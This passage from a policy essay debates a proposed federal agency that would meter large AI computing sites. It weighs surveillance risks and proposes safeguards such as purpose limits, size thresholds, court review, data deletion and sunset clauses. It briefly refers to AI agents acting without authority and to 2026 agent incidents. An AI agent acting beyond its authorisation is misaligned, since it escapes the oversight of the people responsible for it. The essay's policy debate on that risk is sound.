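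The benefits might not justify that risk. Chip readings gave no warning of the 2026 agent incidents, and monitoring based on compute misses dangerous models that need little of it. The public could end up with a powerful surveillance system that mostly monitors honest companies.

Supporters can answer that power is already concentrating in a few companies run by unelected executives. A company could secretly train a model and use it to manipulate markets or seize political influence, and a government without its own evidence might find out too late. This is a serious argument, but it justifies only an agency that can't easily become a similar threat itself.

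### Safeguards

As a first protection, the statute could limit the agency's purpose to finding undeclared clusters, hidden customers and AI agents acting without authority. The statute could also forbid sharing data for tax, immigration or ordinary criminal cases, and bar courts from admitting evidence that officials obtained in breach of those limits. The census example shows that a later legislature can remove such rules, so not collecting data is safer than relying on restrictions on its use.

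Size limits reduce how much data the agency collects. The computing equipment for a 10-megawatt site costs about $380 million, so a register that starts at that size would contain no individuals and very few universities. But a large site may have thousands of small customers, so customers need a separate limit. Seferis and Fist's figure of 10^24 operations would exclude almost all of them. The agency will want to lower its limits as algorithms improve, which is the gradual expansion that critics fear. A fair compromise would let officials raise a limit but require a vote in Congress to lower it. Size limits do little to protect people from monitoring aimed at AI agents, because an agent can run on one server. Companies should therefore keep the logs of what agents do, and the agency should be able to request them only when an incident gives it grounds to.

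Court review would matter most for those logs. A judge could check that a demand concerned a specific incident and covered no more than investigators needed. Secret courts have a poor reputation for this kind of review. The US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders say that officials fixed or withdrew weak applications beforehand, but outsiders could not verify this. An ordinary court should review the agency's demands where possible, and a lawyer with security clearance should argue the other side when the company can't be present.

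Deleting data would limit what a future government could inherit. The sealed equipment could erase raw readings after a few weeks, except for records that a judge has ordered the agency to keep for a named case. Deletion would be harder to verify if the readings were kept in a central archive, because they could easily be copied and the copies would be hard to find. Under the July FRONTIER text, state attorneys general could also sign up to receive incident reports, which would give many more people copies of those reports.

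The agency could publish yearly counts of its alerts, false alarms, site visits, requests for customers' names and breaches of its own rules. Companies should be free to publish how many demands they received, after a delay if an investigation is under way. The FRONTIER Act's annual report would cover only incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form, which is not enough to judge whether officials were abusing their access.

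None of these measures covers the government's own clusters. Congress could require the same meters at federal sites and at private sites doing classified work, with inspectors who report to its intelligence committees. Security agencies would resist, but exempting them would leave the concern about concentrated power largely unaddressed. Congress could also set an end date for the agency. The testing programme in Hawley's bill would close after seven years unless Congress voted to renew it, and a similar deadline would make supporters show what the monitoring had found.
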